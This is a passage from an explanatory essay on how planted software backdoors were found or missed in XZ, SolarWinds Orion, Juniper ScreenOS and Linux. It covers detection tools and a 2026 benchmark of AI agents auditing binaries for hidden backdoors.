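The best-known proposal is reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if two people who compile the same source code under the same conditions get bit-for-bit identical files. Anyone can then rebuild a program and confirm that the distributed copy comes from the published source. This check catches tampering during or after compiling.

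A reproducible-build check alone would have missed the XZ backdoor. Lins and colleagues point out that the malicious code was already in the release files from which distributions built their packages, so an honest rebuild would have reproduced it exactly. XZ's build history supports them. In *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, Malka (2025) rebuilt the basic packages from 17 versions of the NixOS distribution, dating from 2017 to 2023, and found XZ reproducible every time.

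Comparing the release files with the repository would have exposed the altered file in XZ, but Malka explains why this works poorly as a general way to detect tampering. Maintainers often add manuals and ready-made build scripts to a release on purpose, so many legitimate projects would fail the comparison. The altered file in XZ was of a kind that maintainers routinely add, and a tired reviewer could easily have approved it.

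Distributions could avoid the problem by building from the repository directly, or from the archive that a site such as GitHub generates from it automatically, but few did in 2024. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet-facing servers depend on. Only 10 used the automatic archive, and for 9 the researchers could not establish where the code had come from. The rest used separately made release files. PostgreSQL, Freund's own project, has made its release files reproducible, so anyone can check that they were made from the repository without tampering.

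Malka's proposal combines the two ideas: a distribution would build the program twice, once from the release files and once from the repository, and compare the results. Extra manuals would not change the compiled program, but a backdoor would. When he tried this on the bad version of XZ with the backdoor active, the library built from the release files was 258 kilobytes and the one built from the repository was 210.

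NixOS had distributed the bad version, but the backdoor was inactive there because its author had targeted other distributions. Malka reports that the two NixOS builds were therefore identical, and that he had to activate the backdoor artificially before his test detected anything. The test would have worked on a targeted distribution if somebody there had been running it. It also assumes that the build tools have not been compromised. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma, Monperrus and colleagues, 2026) showed that one compromised tool can undermine trust in everything rebuilt with it.

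*Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes Foreman, a tool that watches which files each stage of a build opens. The researchers gave it a rule that the compiling stage may not read test files. When they built the backdoored version of XZ, Foreman issued two warnings, which named exactly the two files that held the malicious code. The rule is sensible for most software and doesn't depend on knowing how the backdoor works. But the researchers wrote it for XZ after the attack, when they already knew which files to watch, so the result doesn't show that a distribution would have chosen the same rule beforehand.

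Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026) believe that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts to plant backdoors in widely used open-source projects. *Not In My Git Yard* presents their detection tool, Lily, which uses fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Lily raises an alarm if the new version of a program does something that the old version did not do with the same input and that is also unusual for the new version. The researchers planted known backdoors in 13 programs and gave Lily ten minutes for each test. It caught the backdoor in 90% of runs on single changes and 83% of runs on whole releases. The false alarm rates on harmless code were 0.2% for single changes and 4.3% for whole releases.

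Kokkonis and colleagues conclude that Lily would probably have stopped three real attacks, on the web language PHP and the file-transfer programs ProFTPD and vsFTPd. Their study does not include XZ, and they acknowledge that fuzzing may fail to activate a backdoor designed to resist it.

Even a low rate of false alarms matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose a distribution vets 10,000 releases and one of them has a backdoor. At Lily's rates, it would get about 430 false alarms and have an 83% chance of catching the backdoor. Checking that many alarms may still be practical, because Lily also picks out the suspicious lines, fewer than a dozen even in very large updates. In the vsFTPd case, it reduced 1,407 changed lines to seven, and a competent reviewer could see from those seven that the code opened the machine to outsiders.

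## SolarWinds, 2020: an alert about a newly registered phone

Freund found the XZ backdoor before it had spread far beyond pre-release versions of Linux. Four years earlier, about 18,000 organisations had received a backdoor in ordinary updates to Orion, a commercial product made by the Texas company SolarWinds. Roughly nine months passed before anyone recognised it. IT departments use Orion to monitor every server, firewall and printer on a network from one screen, so it has access to nearly everything.

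### From one company's build system to 18,000 customers

Intruders broke into SolarWinds and tampered with its build process, which automatically compiles the source code. According to NPR's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*, Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike, who led the investigation for SolarWinds, traced the first change to 12 September 2019. The intruders had added a harmless fragment of code, apparently to test whether altered code would reach customers. It did, and they returned in February 2020 with the backdoor, which investigators call SUNBURST. SolarWinds unknowingly distributed it in updates released between March and June.

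The intruders did not change the source code, so it contained no sign of the backdoor. SolarWinds digitally signs its updates so that customers can detect tampering, but it signed these after the intruders had inserted the backdoor. A reproducible-build check, which would have missed the XZ backdoor, might have caught this one if SolarWinds had rebuilt the software on a clean machine. Only SolarWinds could have run that check, because its customers did not have the source code.

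The intruders never spied on most of the organisations that received the backdoor. If an Orion server could reach the internet, the backdoor sent out a short message identifying the organisation, and the intruders picked the ones that interested them. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, which the intruders also got into, said in an alert that they had not gone further into every organisation they could have.

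Counts of the real targets vary. At the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021), a witness said Microsoft had counted about 60 organisations and the government about 100. SolarWinds' chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, later told NPR the intruders had compromised about 100 companies and a dozen government agencies. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Guts SEC Case Against SolarWinds Over Cyber Practices* gives dozens of companies and at least nine agencies. By any of these counts, the intruders spied on fewer than 1% of recipients. The White House blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, but Russia denied it.

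At the hearing, Senator Ron Wyden objected to the impression that the hackers were too formidable for anyone to stop. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had told him that its Orion server had no internet connection, so the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Ramakrishna agreed that Orion did not need an internet connection for its regular work. Keeping the server offline protected the IRS even though nobody there knew about the backdoor, but it did not help anyone discover it.

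### FireEye's investigation

FireEye, the company that found the backdoor, was in the business of investigating break-ins and handled more than 1,000 in 2020. Its chief executive, Kevin Mandia, described the discovery to both houses of Congress in February 2021.

To log in from outside, FireEye's employees needed a password and a code sent to a registered phone. *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc* (Mandia, 2021) describes an alert in late November 2020 indicating that one employee's account had registered a second phone for the codes. This often happens when a popular new phone comes out, but FireEye investigated. According to NPR, a member of the security team called the employee and learned that he had not registered the phone, which meant somebody else was using his account.

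By then, the intruder had been in the network for several months. Urgent Communications' *SolarWinds attackers lurked for ‘several months’ in FireEye’s network* quotes Mandia as saying that the visits lasted two or three hours and were perhaps a week apart, so there had been little to notice.

More than 100 employees then worked almost around the clock. They compared the evidence with FireEye's records of 17 years of break-ins and concluded that a foreign intelligence service was probably responsible. Neither Microsoft nor the US intelligence agencies FireEye asked had seen the internet addresses the intruder had used. The investigators found that the intruder had taken the tools FireEye uses to test its customers' defences. On 8 December the company announced the break-in, although it still did not know how the intruder had got in.

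Over the following days, the investigators exhausted almost every other lead. The earliest evidence of the intruder was on a server running Orion, so they took Orion apart. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the update contained 18,000 files, 3,500 of them executable, and that his staff had to deal with more than a million lines of assembly code, a barely readable form of machine instructions. He said "this was the last place you'd look for an intrusion".

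FireEye telephoned SolarWinds on Saturday 12 December, 15 months to the day after the test fragment. Both companies disclosed the attack the next day. FireEye also published technical signs of the attack so that other organisations could check their networks. FireEye, Microsoft and the internet company GoDaddy used a feature of the backdoor's code to shut it down remotely, but this did not remove intruders who had already moved further into a network.

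The alert concerned a phone registration, though people often shorten the story to "one suspicious login". It exposed an intruder in FireEye's network but gave no sign that anything was wrong with SolarWinds. A hundred specialists then worked for about two more weeks to find the backdoor, and they reached Orion largely by eliminating everything else. The Record's *Sen. Warner Says U.S. ‘Underestimate[s] and Underreport[s]’ on Russian Hacks* quotes Mandia as saying that there is "no magical wand" for finding backdoors in software that everyone buys and trusts. His staff knew which product to examine because of thousands of hours of earlier work.

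Under the rule set out earlier, the first signal was an anomaly, which a standing alarm flagged, and the confirmation was an audit. The person who phoned the employee was checking for misuse of his account, so this discovery was not an accident, unlike the Athens and XZ discoveries.

### Three investigations that stopped short

Three other investigations had already led to an Orion server that year, and all of them ended without finding the backdoor.

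| When in 2020 | Who investigated | What they saw | What they suspected | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May to July | US Justice Department, with Mandiant, Microsoft and SolarWinds | An Orion server contacting an unfamiliar system | Hackers exploiting a flaw in Orion | Recognition |
| June and July | Volexity, for a think tank | An intruder who had probably come in through the Orion server | A bad update or an unknown flaw | Pursuit |
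| From late September | Palo Alto Networks, with SolarWinds | An Orion server downloading a malicious program | An isolated attack | Recognition |

The Justice Department's case became public only in April 2023, when the journalist Kim Zetter reported it in Wired. The department was running a trial version of Orion when it noticed the unusual traffic, about two months after the first updates containing the backdoor. It brought in Microsoft and Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins. The investigators suspected that hackers had broken into the server running Orion, and SolarWinds' engineers looked for a flaw that would have let them in but found none. Contact between the investigators and SolarWinds stopped in July with the question still open, and the department bought the software in August.

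The engineers were looking for a mistake in their own code, but the problem was code that somebody else had added. They could not have found it by searching only the source code. Mandiant's part in this is more surprising, because its owner, FireEye, was the company that recognised the backdoor in December. FireEye had therefore already helped to investigate a trace of the same backdoor in the spring.

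In January 2021 the Justice Department said that on 24 December it had learned of "previously unknown malicious activity" (Fortune, *Justice Department email accounts compromised in SolarWinds cyberattack*, 2021). The statement was about intruders reaching some 3% of the department's email accounts, so it may have been accurate. But it didn't mention that the department had been investigating an Orion server seven months earlier.

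Volexity, a security company near Washington, dealt with the same intruders three times at one American think tank. In the first incident, according to Help Net Security's *SolarWinds hackers’ capabilities include bypassing MFA*, it found tools that had let them stay unnoticed for several years. Volexity removed the intruders, who returned through a flaw in the email system. Satter (2020), in *Experts who wrestled with SolarWinds hackers say cleanup could take months*, reports that the team had nearly finished a clean-up when a strange pattern in the logs showed that the spies were reading email again, despite new passwords. According to SecurityWeek's *Group Behind SolarWinds Hack Bypassed MFA to Access Emails*, the email server's logs from the second incident showed that a password had been accepted, but the service that handled the second login step had no record of any attempt.

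The third time, in June and July 2020, the intruders came in through Orion. Volexity's founder, Steven Adair, later told NPR that his team "thought it might be related to a bad update with SolarWinds". That was almost exactly right, but hindsight may have sharpened his memory. In December 2020 Volexity had said only that the Orion server was the likely source and that it had not known whether the intruders had used an unknown flaw or some other means. Volexity made sure that no intruders were left in the client's network and took the matter no further. It told neither SolarWinds nor the government, because it thought it had too little evidence. This was five months before the campaign became public, according to Zero Day's *How Volexity Discovered the SolarWinds Hacking Campaign*. Volexity made the connection only in December, using the technical signs that FireEye had published.

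Palo Alto Networks is also a security company, and its research team, Unit 42, has described what happened on the company's network. On 29 September Palo Alto's Orion server looked up an internet address that the intruders controlled. Six days later the server downloaded a malicious program, which Palo Alto's security software detected from its behaviour and blocked. The company isolated the server, informed SolarWinds, established that it had lost no data and concluded that the incident was a one-off.

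Ramakrishna described a longer effort. He told NPR that the two companies worked on the problem for three months, could not identify an attack on the software's supply chain, and closed the ticket. If they closed it before the disclosure on 13 December, they must have worked on it for less time, because the disclosure came only ten weeks after the blocked download. It was probably easier to stop because Palo Alto had blocked the download and the program had done no harm, which made finding out how it had arrived less urgent.

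### Detecting an intruder and detecting a backdoor

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the problem to finding someone in a building and then working out how they got in. There are usually several plausible answers. At the same hearing, Senator Mark Warner cited a press report that up to 30% of the victims had not been reached through SolarWinds. Mandia said that the most common other route was trying passwords, some of them probably stolen from other companies, on many accounts. When a stranger is using an employee's account, the cause is usually a stolen password, so an investigator will reasonably suspect that first.

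The intruders also soon stopped relying on the backdoor. According to Mandia, they first took credentials that let them log in to a chosen network as ordinary employees. Most of what they did after that looked like staff reading email. Defenders had to remove the backdoor as well as change the passwords and remove the intruders, because either step alone would have left a way in.

At more than 99% of the organisations with the backdoor, nobody had used it to get in, so an alarm for suspicious phones or logins had nothing to detect, however well it worked. The government's detection system, Einstein, could not help either. Christopher Krebs, who had been in charge of protecting federal civilian networks, told NPR that it caught only known threats, and it did not scan software updates.

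Infected servers looked up the intruders' internet address to report in, so even a backdoor that was never used left a trace. When Unit 42 later searched its logs, it found requests for that address from April to November 2020, with a peak in July. Before FireEye published the address, an administrator reading such a log could not have known that it was dangerous, but could have asked why a network-monitoring server was contacting an unfamiliar address. The Justice Department did ask, and its investigators then looked for a flaw in the software.

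### How far it was luck

Warner asked at the hearing whether everyone would "still be in the dark" if FireEye had not detected the intruder and decided to say so. Senator Marco Rubio thought the operation might still have been under way in that case.

Parts of the discovery were planned. FireEye had an alarm for odd phone registrations, and before the break-in it had installed tools that record what an intruder does. It also chose to follow up the alarm, which took only a phone call. But if the employee had happened to buy a new phone that week, he could have said in good faith that the registration was his, and FireEye might have closed the matter.

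The intruders' choice of a security company was less a matter of chance than it seems. Mandia told NPR that FireEye is on the target list whenever states spy on computer networks, and spies who want such a company's secrets have to enter a network where people investigate break-ins every day. Still, the choice of target did not guarantee discovery. Palo Alto Networks was also a target, Microsoft was among the victims, and Mandiant and Microsoft had both worked on the Justice Department's case.

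FireEye's investigation stood out for how long it went on. Intruders had stolen the company's own tools and it did not know how, and it could assign a hundred specialists without asking a client to pay for them. A hundred people working forty hours a week for two weeks put in 8,000 hours. Volexity's client was a think tank, which had little reason to pay for a similar effort once the intruders were gone. Chance therefore played a small part in the alarm, but it mattered more that the victim happened to be FireEye, because most victims would have stopped investigating before Orion was the only lead left.

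Warner went further in January 2021 and said that without FireEye the intrusion would still be undetected. That is hard to know. Three investigations had led to Orion servers between May and October, and more would probably have followed, but the backdoor might have disappeared before any of them found it. The affected versions all dated from March to June 2020, so a customer who later installed a clean version would have unknowingly removed the backdoor, as Vodafone did with the rogue code on one of its switches. By then the intruders could log in to the networks they cared about without the backdoor.

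### Mandia's proposal for confidential sharing

Mandia thought that victims could warn each other much faster. Companies keep quiet about break-ins because they fear lawsuits, a falling share price and bad publicity. They also need time to understand what happened. Mandia told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that a company can have useful technical information on the first day but not understand its own incident until three months later. If the law requires only a full public disclosure, that information arrives months late.

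He therefore proposed separating the two. A company would quickly and confidentially pass on the technical signs of an attack, then inform the people affected once it knew who they were. A small group of government agencies and security companies, which he called "first responders", would share the information among themselves and warn likely victims. Mandia offered the US Aviation Safety Reporting System as a model. Pilots and air traffic controllers voluntarily report incidents to it without being punished, and it circulates the lessons anonymously. He also wanted legal protection for companies that report, including a rule keeping the reports out of civil lawsuits.

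The idea suits Volexity's case well because a system like the one for pilots is meant to collect reports from people who have a suspicion but no proof, as Volexity did. By October 2020, an office that received all three reports would have known of three separate break-ins involving Orion servers and could have asked what they had in common.

The other two cases are less encouraging, because SolarWinds knew about both the Justice Department's server and Palo Alto's and still did not find the backdoor. Voluntary reporting would also miss companies that prefer silence, and Warner said people would be surprised by how many well-known firms had not come forward. Smith supported a legal duty to notify the government, and Mandia accepted one so long as the notice stayed confidential. His company, FireEye, had an interest in the outcome, since it would presumably have been one of the first responders.

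Confidentiality also disadvantages customers. An organisation running Orion in the summer of 2020 would have wanted to hear about an unexplained break-in elsewhere, even an ambiguous one, so that it could disconnect the server from the internet. Under Mandia's plan, it would have depended on the first responders to pass on the warning. To find the backdoor, one of those responders would still have had to reverse-engineer Orion based on three inconclusive reports.

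## Juniper, 2015: a code review, and what deliberate checks miss

FireEye took Orion apart only after ruling out nearly every other explanation for a break-in, whereas Juniper, a Californian maker of network equipment, reported finding two planted backdoors while reviewing its own code. Of the cases so far, this is the closest to a deliberate audit that worked. But the backdoors had been in the product for years by then, and outside researchers soon found an older weakness that Juniper had not mentioned.

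### The announcement

The product was NetScreen, a line of firewalls, which control what traffic may enter and leave a network. NetScreen devices run an operating system called ScreenOS. They also provide virtual private networks (VPNs), encrypted connections that let employees in distant offices or at home use the network over the internet without outsiders reading the traffic. According to Bloomberg's *Juniper Breach Mystery Starts to Clear With New Details on Hackers* (2021), the customers included major banks, nine of the top ten telecommunications companies and the US Defense Department.

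On 17 December 2015, Juniper's chief information officer told customers that the company had found unauthorised code in ScreenOS during "a recent internal code review" (Worrall, 2015, *Important Announcement about ScreenOS®*). One of the two changes let anyone who knew a certain password log in as an administrator. The other could let someone who could monitor VPN traffic decrypt it. Juniper had received no reports of anyone using either, and it urged customers to install corrected versions at once.

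The lack of reports was not very reassuring. Juniper warned in a technical bulletin that customers could not tell whether someone had decrypted their VPN traffic. A login with the password would leave a small record, but a skilled intruder could delete it.

Both backdoors went undetected for a long time. Academic and independent researchers reverse-engineered dozens of ScreenOS versions to work out when each change appeared. Their paper, *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues, 2018), reports that the decryption change was in versions released in August and September 2012, more than three years before the announcement. It dates the first version with the password to April 2013, but Bloomberg's sources say the intruders added it in 2014. Juniper's file dates, release notes and website do not agree exactly on any of the dates, which may explain part of the difference.

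### Why Juniper looked

Juniper has never publicly explained what prompted the review. In June 2020, 16 members of Congress asked the company for the results of its investigation. *Wyden, Lee, Booker and 13 House Members Question Juniper Networks*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, said that Juniper had "never publicly accounted for the incident".

The company's general counsel replied in July. According to Juniper Networks (2020), a "sophisticated nation-state hacking unit" had probably carried out the intrusions. The attacker had been able to read and change the ScreenOS source code, and had bypassed its protections. Juniper had hired an outside forensics firm and reported the attack to the FBI. The letter gives no reason for the review, and Juniper declined to publish further details because of competition.

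The reason for the review affects what we can learn from the case. If it was routine, then periodic code review can find a backdoor that nobody suspects, even if it takes three years. If somebody had warned Juniper, much of the credit belongs to the tip. One possible tip had been public since 2013, when the German magazine Der Spiegel reported on a leaked catalogue of spying tools, including one for Juniper firewalls named FEEDTROUGH. When Tom's Hardware's *Juniper Finds Backdoor In NetScreen Firewalls, Possibly Already Exposed By NSA Whistleblower* raised a possible connection, Juniper repeated its statement about the code review. The company may also have checked the code because it found signs of an intruder on its network.

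The review may not have been routine, though the evidence for this is slight. According to Juniper's letter, the company was already retiring ScreenOS when it announced further changes to it in 2016, and a company is less likely to choose an old product for a thorough routine review. But banks and government agencies still depended on ScreenOS, which would have been reason enough to review it. Under the classification used for the other cases, an audit confirmed the backdoor, and the first signal is unclear.

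### Dual EC and its constant

Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't guess. A device makes them with a random number generator, a program that turns a small secret starting value into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who can predict the stream can work out the encryption keys and read the traffic.

The change that allowed decryption affected a random number generator called Dual EC. The NSA designed it, and the standards institute NIST included it in a federal standard in 2006. Dual EC relies on a public constant. In 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed that whoever chooses the constant can create a matching secret number at the same time, then use it with a short sample of the generator's output to predict everything that follows. Other people can't tell from the constant whether whoever chose it kept such a number.

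This showed that a backdoor was possible but not that anyone had planted one. Stronger evidence came in September 2013, when the New York Times published an article, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, which strongly implied that the NSA had designed the generator to be breakable. NIST then withdrew its recommendation. Reuters reported the same year that the security company RSA had accepted $10 million from the NSA in a deal that made Dual EC the default in its encryption software. The NSA has declined to address the allegations about the algorithm. Cryptographers had identified the weakness by analysis six years before the leak persuaded most people that it was deliberate.

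Juniper added Dual EC to ScreenOS in October 2008, the year after Shumow and Ferguson's warning, but replaced the NSA's constant with its own. A former senior US intelligence official and three Juniper employees told Bloomberg that the Defense Department had insisted on the generator and made some future contracts depend on it. They said the company's engineers knew about the suspected backdoor. The department declined to discuss its dealings with Juniper.

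The technical evidence for this account is mixed. Checkoway, Cohney and colleagues, in *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, measured Dual EC as roughly 125 times slower than Juniper's previous generator, so engineers would hardly have chosen it for speed. But they found that Juniper never sought federal certification for Dual EC in ScreenOS, which is odd if the purpose was to satisfy a government buyer, though the buyer may have cared only that the generator was included.

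In 2012 intruders replaced Juniper's constant with one whose secret number they presumably held. The product already contained a design that allowed a way into the encryption, so they did not have to build one.

### Juniper's assurance of 2013

In October 2013, after NIST had withdrawn its recommendation of Dual EC, Juniper publicly acknowledged that ScreenOS used it but gave two reasons why customers should not be vulnerable. It said ScreenOS used Juniper's own constant and fed Dual EC's output into an older generator, so outsiders would see only the older generator's output.

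Both reasons were wrong. By then ScreenOS had contained the intruders' constant for more than a year. A programming error from 2008 also kept the older generator from running in the default configuration, so customers' devices were sending out Dual EC's numbers directly.

This was probably Juniper's best chance to find the backdoor early. The constant was being widely discussed, and Juniper was telling customers which one it used. Comparing the constant in the current software with the one Juniper's engineers had originally chosen would have revealed the intrusion 26 months before the company discovered it. Juniper has not described how it prepared the assurance, but the mistakes suggest the writers relied on the intended design without checking the software customers were running.

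### The older weakness

As soon as Juniper released corrected versions of ScreenOS, researchers around the world began comparing them with the faulty ones. They found that Juniper had repaired the decryption backdoor by restoring its own constant. This was puzzling because, if the 2013 assurance had been accurate, the older generator would have made a bad constant harmless.

Willem Pinckaers, an outside researcher, was the first to explain the flaw publicly. Several experienced researchers had already read the same short routine, knowing it probably contained a bug. According to Checkoway and colleagues, they missed it because the routine looks correct unless the reader also knows what another part of the program does to a shared value.

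Four of the changes in the 2008 version were each necessary for the decryption attack that the researchers demonstrated. Together, these changes meant that anyone with the secret number for Juniper's original constant could have read some customers' VPN traffic as early as 2008, four years before the intruders changed anything. Juniper has never explained how it generated that constant, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone had the secret number.

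The researchers also cannot tell whether the 2008 weakness was a planted backdoor. As far as they know, Juniper's own engineers made the changes. In an earlier analysis, Checkoway and colleagues attribute the design to a mixture of deliberate decisions, accidents and oversights. If somebody intended the weakness, it would be a real example of what Thomas and Francillon call a deniable backdoor. They had only a demonstration of one. Juniper's emails and records of code changes might settle the question, but the company has not released them.

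Juniper described its audit as a search for unauthorised code. The 2008 design was authorised, so reviewers could have done that search perfectly and still left the design in place. Worrall (2016), in *Advancing the Security of Juniper Products*, reported that Juniper and an outside organisation had found no other unauthorised code in ScreenOS. They had also searched Junos, the system on most of Juniper's current products, concentrating on "hot spots" such as encryption and login code. Worrall maintained that the corrected ScreenOS was safe with Dual EC still in it, but promised to replace both generators in the first half of 2016. Checkoway and colleagues say Juniper made this commitment only after the press had covered their findings.

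An accredited laboratory also missed the problem. It certified ScreenOS as using the older generator without noticing that this generator never ran. Customers would have found nothing by testing their devices, because the numbers produced with the intruders' constant were indistinguishable from those produced with Juniper's. Recording VPN traffic elsewhere on the internet and decrypting it would not have disturbed the device either. The wiretap in Athens and the XZ backdoor both caused faults that users could notice, but at Juniper the main traces were in the code and in the intruders' activity on the company's network.

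### Intrusions noticed and misread

Juniper noticed the intruders, according to two people involved in its investigation and an internal document that Bloomberg reviewed. In 2012 it discovered that hackers had stolen a file containing the ScreenOS source code from an engineer's computer. It did not realise that they soon returned, entered a server where it prepared new versions of ScreenOS, and changed the constant. It detected another intrusion in 2014, but the investigators concluded that the two incidents were unrelated and that the hackers only wanted trade secrets. Juniper reported both incidents to the FBI and the Defense Department but played down their importance.

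Theft of trade secrets was a sensible first guess, since some spies steal source code only to copy it. But a stolen copy also helps someone who wants to alter the program, because they need to understand it first. Like the Justice Department's investigators with SolarWinds, Juniper's investigators found a trace and pursued it but failed to recognise what it was. In 2012 they had no reason to ask whether the code in later releases was still Juniper's own.

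Bloomberg's sources attribute the attack to APT 5, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The security company Mandiant helped Juniper reach that conclusion. China's foreign ministry objected to attributing attacks without conclusive evidence, and Juniper has not named a country.

### Comparing copies and reading code

In the 2003 attempt on the Linux kernel, intruders also changed only a tiny amount of code, in a place where a reader might easily accept it. But the nightly job that compared two copies of the code exposed the change, and the developers removed it in less than 24 hours.

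The job began after users complained in August 2003 that some files in the public CVS copy were out of date. In *BK2CVS problem (fixed)*, McVoy (2003) told them he had repaired the files and installed tools to prevent a recurrence. The tools compared the contents of the master and CVS copies, then compared checksums on his company's internal machine with those on the public server. A full run took about 13 minutes. Three months later, a comparison of the same kind exposed the backdoor.

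This makes the discovery harder to classify. McVoy's November remark about trusting nobody suggested that the discovery was not an accident, but his August message gives stale files as a reason for the checks. If the checks were meant only to catch stale files, the discovery was an accident. He may well have had both reasons in mind, so "unclear" is the safer label for the Linux case.

Comparing copies shows whether code matches the version somebody approved. A computer can check this every night for every file, and it detects one changed character as reliably as a thousand new lines, without anyone having to guess the author's intentions. But from the comparison alone, the Linux developers would have known only that two files differed. Reading code to find out what it does is harder, and the result depends on the reader's skill, time and suspicions.

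| Change | Comparing copies or versions | Reading the code |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, 2003 | Exposed the change within a day | Some experts saw only odd code, others recognised a backdoor |
| Juniper's constant, 2012 | Would have shown an unexplained change | The constant looks like any other number |
| Juniper's design, 2008 | Copies would have matched, since Juniper approved it | Several experts missed the key error before one found it |
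| SolarWinds, 2020 | A clean rebuild might have differed from the product | The source code contained no backdoor |

Comparing two copies of the code exposes a malicious change only if the reference copy doesn't contain it too. The Linux intruder altered the public copy but not the master, and McVoy thought that slipping the same change into the master unnoticed would be close to impossible, because its system kept better track of who had changed what. Theodore Ts'o, another kernel developer, was less confident. He pointed out that a harmful change could reach the master disguised as a repair, in which case both copies would contain it and the nightly job would report nothing. Jia Tan's position at XZ Utils was even harder to defend against, because a maintainer helps decide which changes are approved. Ts'o wanted every change to be digitally signed so that anyone could verify who had made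 it, though a signature does not show whether the signer is honest.

At Juniper, the intruders had reached the server where the company prepared new releases and had bypassed its protections for the code. Comparing the code each night with a copy the intruders could not reach might have caught both backdoors. Comparing each new release with the previous one, as outside researchers later did to date the changes, might also have caught them. Releases contain many legitimate differences, and a busy reviewer could have overlooked one altered number. But engineers seldom have a reason to change a constant in a random number generator, so a rule requiring an explanation for such changes would have produced few false alarms.

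Neither comparison would have revealed the problem with the 2008 design. To find it, someone had to read the code and check whether it did what Juniper thought it did.

### How often reviewers find the flaw

In a real product, nobody knows how many backdoors reviewers missed. Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what is in the code.

*Hack-a-Vote* (Bannet, Price and colleagues, 2004) describes a course assignment at Rice University in which students planted flaws in a simple electronic voting program and other students audited it. The flaws proved easy to introduce and difficult to detect. Dan Wallach, one of the researchers, said some years later that students often found the planted changes, but not always, and that the software in real voting machines is much larger and more complex. The students were not professional auditors, but they had the advantage of expecting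 foul play.

Professional developers also miss vulnerabilities. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, and none found all seven. More experience did not necessarily make a reviewer more accurate. Developers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have come from being more willing to call something a flaw. The vulnerabilities were all of common types, and reviewers would probably do worse against someone trying to mislead them.

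Adding reviewers should help, but less than it would if their chances of spotting a flaw were independent. If five people each had an independent 40% chance, at least one would spot the flaw about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). But code that misleads one careful reader is likely to mislead the next. The experts who read Juniper's routine before Pinckaers all made the same mistake.

Reviewers' expectations also affect what they find. In experiments where developers reviewed the same code twice, a significant number who had missed a common vulnerability found it after researchers warned them it was there. But in another experiment, with 146 participants, many still missed a flaw after a warning when the way to attack it was less obvious. Juniper's silence about why it reviewed its code is more frustrating as a result, because a team told to look for a backdoor in the encryption code would have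 had a much easier job than one doing a routine review.

### AI agents as auditors

Skilled reviewers are scarce, and reverse-engineering a compiled program takes them a long time. AI agents, AI models that can use software tools and work through a task in many steps, could make such audits much cheaper. In February 2026 the software company Quesma published BinaryAudit, a test of how well agents perform such audits.

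Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026), in *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries and asked AI + Ghidra*, planted backdoors in several open-source network programs, including a web server and a login service. They gave AI agents only the compiled programs and standard reverse-engineering tools. In most tasks, an agent had to identify the exact function that contained the backdoor. The researchers had made little effort to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled human could find them relatively easily.

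The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro managed 44% and Claude Opus 4.5 managed 37%. In one task, Opus 4.5 found a backdoor in the web server within five minutes. In 28% of the tests on clean programs, the models reported backdoors or other problems that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, described a backdoor in how a server read its settings, but parts of what it described were not in the source code.

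In one case, Opus 4.6 missed a backdoor made of seven lines that the researchers had added to a network program. The lines made the program run any command sent to it in a certain kind of message. Opus 4.6 found the right function and saw that it ran commands, but dismissed the code as a normal feature of the program without checking where the commands came from. Like some of the Linux programmers, the model had found the trace but failed to recognize what it was.

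Other failures came from searching in the wrong place. A program may contain thousands of functions, and the agents often examined them at random or searched for obvious keywords. They did worse on larger files and on backdoors that resembled legitimate means of access. The available tools also limited the agents. Grabowski and colleagues left out programs written in Go because the free tools could not handle them properly, although a commercial one could.

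Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* reports results for 26 models on 33 tasks, and gives false alarms separately for the leading models. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 49% of the backdoors and raised false alarms on 17% of clean programs. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Codex found 46% with no false alarms at its highest effort setting. The same model is listed at only 9% without that setting, so a poor result may partly reflect how much computing the tester paid for.

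False alarms are a much bigger problem here than for Lily, the tool that vets new versions of open-source programs. If one program in 10,000 had a backdoor, an auditor who checked them all at Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates would get about 1,700 false alarms, compared with Lily's 430, and would have a 49% chance of catching the real backdoor. Only about one alarm in 3,500 would be correct. Grabowski and colleagues think a practical tool would need a false alarm rate below 0.001%.

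GPT-5.2 Codex raised no false alarms, which looks much better, but the test is too small to show that its true rate is that low. Even if all 33 tasks had used clean programs, a model with a true false alarm rate of almost 9% would raise no false alarms about one time in twenty. Testing for a rate of 0.001% would take hundreds of thousands of clean programs.

These figures also go out of date quickly. The best score rose from 21% for a model released in March 2025 to 49% for one released in February 2026. AI companies have since released much stronger models, so today's agents would probably do considerably better on the same tasks.

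Agents can already be useful where a backdoor is more likely. FireEye's investigators had strong reasons to suspect Orion before they opened it, and even an unreliable agent could have suggested which of Orion's thousands of files a person should check first. At Juniper, such an agent might have noticed the hidden password in the compiled software. It would have been much less likely to notice the altered constant, which looks like a random number whether or not somebody holds the matching secret. An auditor would have had to give the agent an older version of ScreenOS as well and ask it what had changed.

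## When the maker or an insider planted it: tips, leaks and outside examiners

Juniper wanted the unauthorised code out of its firewalls, but an internal audit is a much weaker safeguard when the person who runs it, or the company itself, planted the backdoor. A security director who has planted a backdoor can protect it by choosing which machines the auditors examine, on which day, and which copy of the program they treat as the approved one. The director will probably also be among the first to hear if anyone finds something odd.

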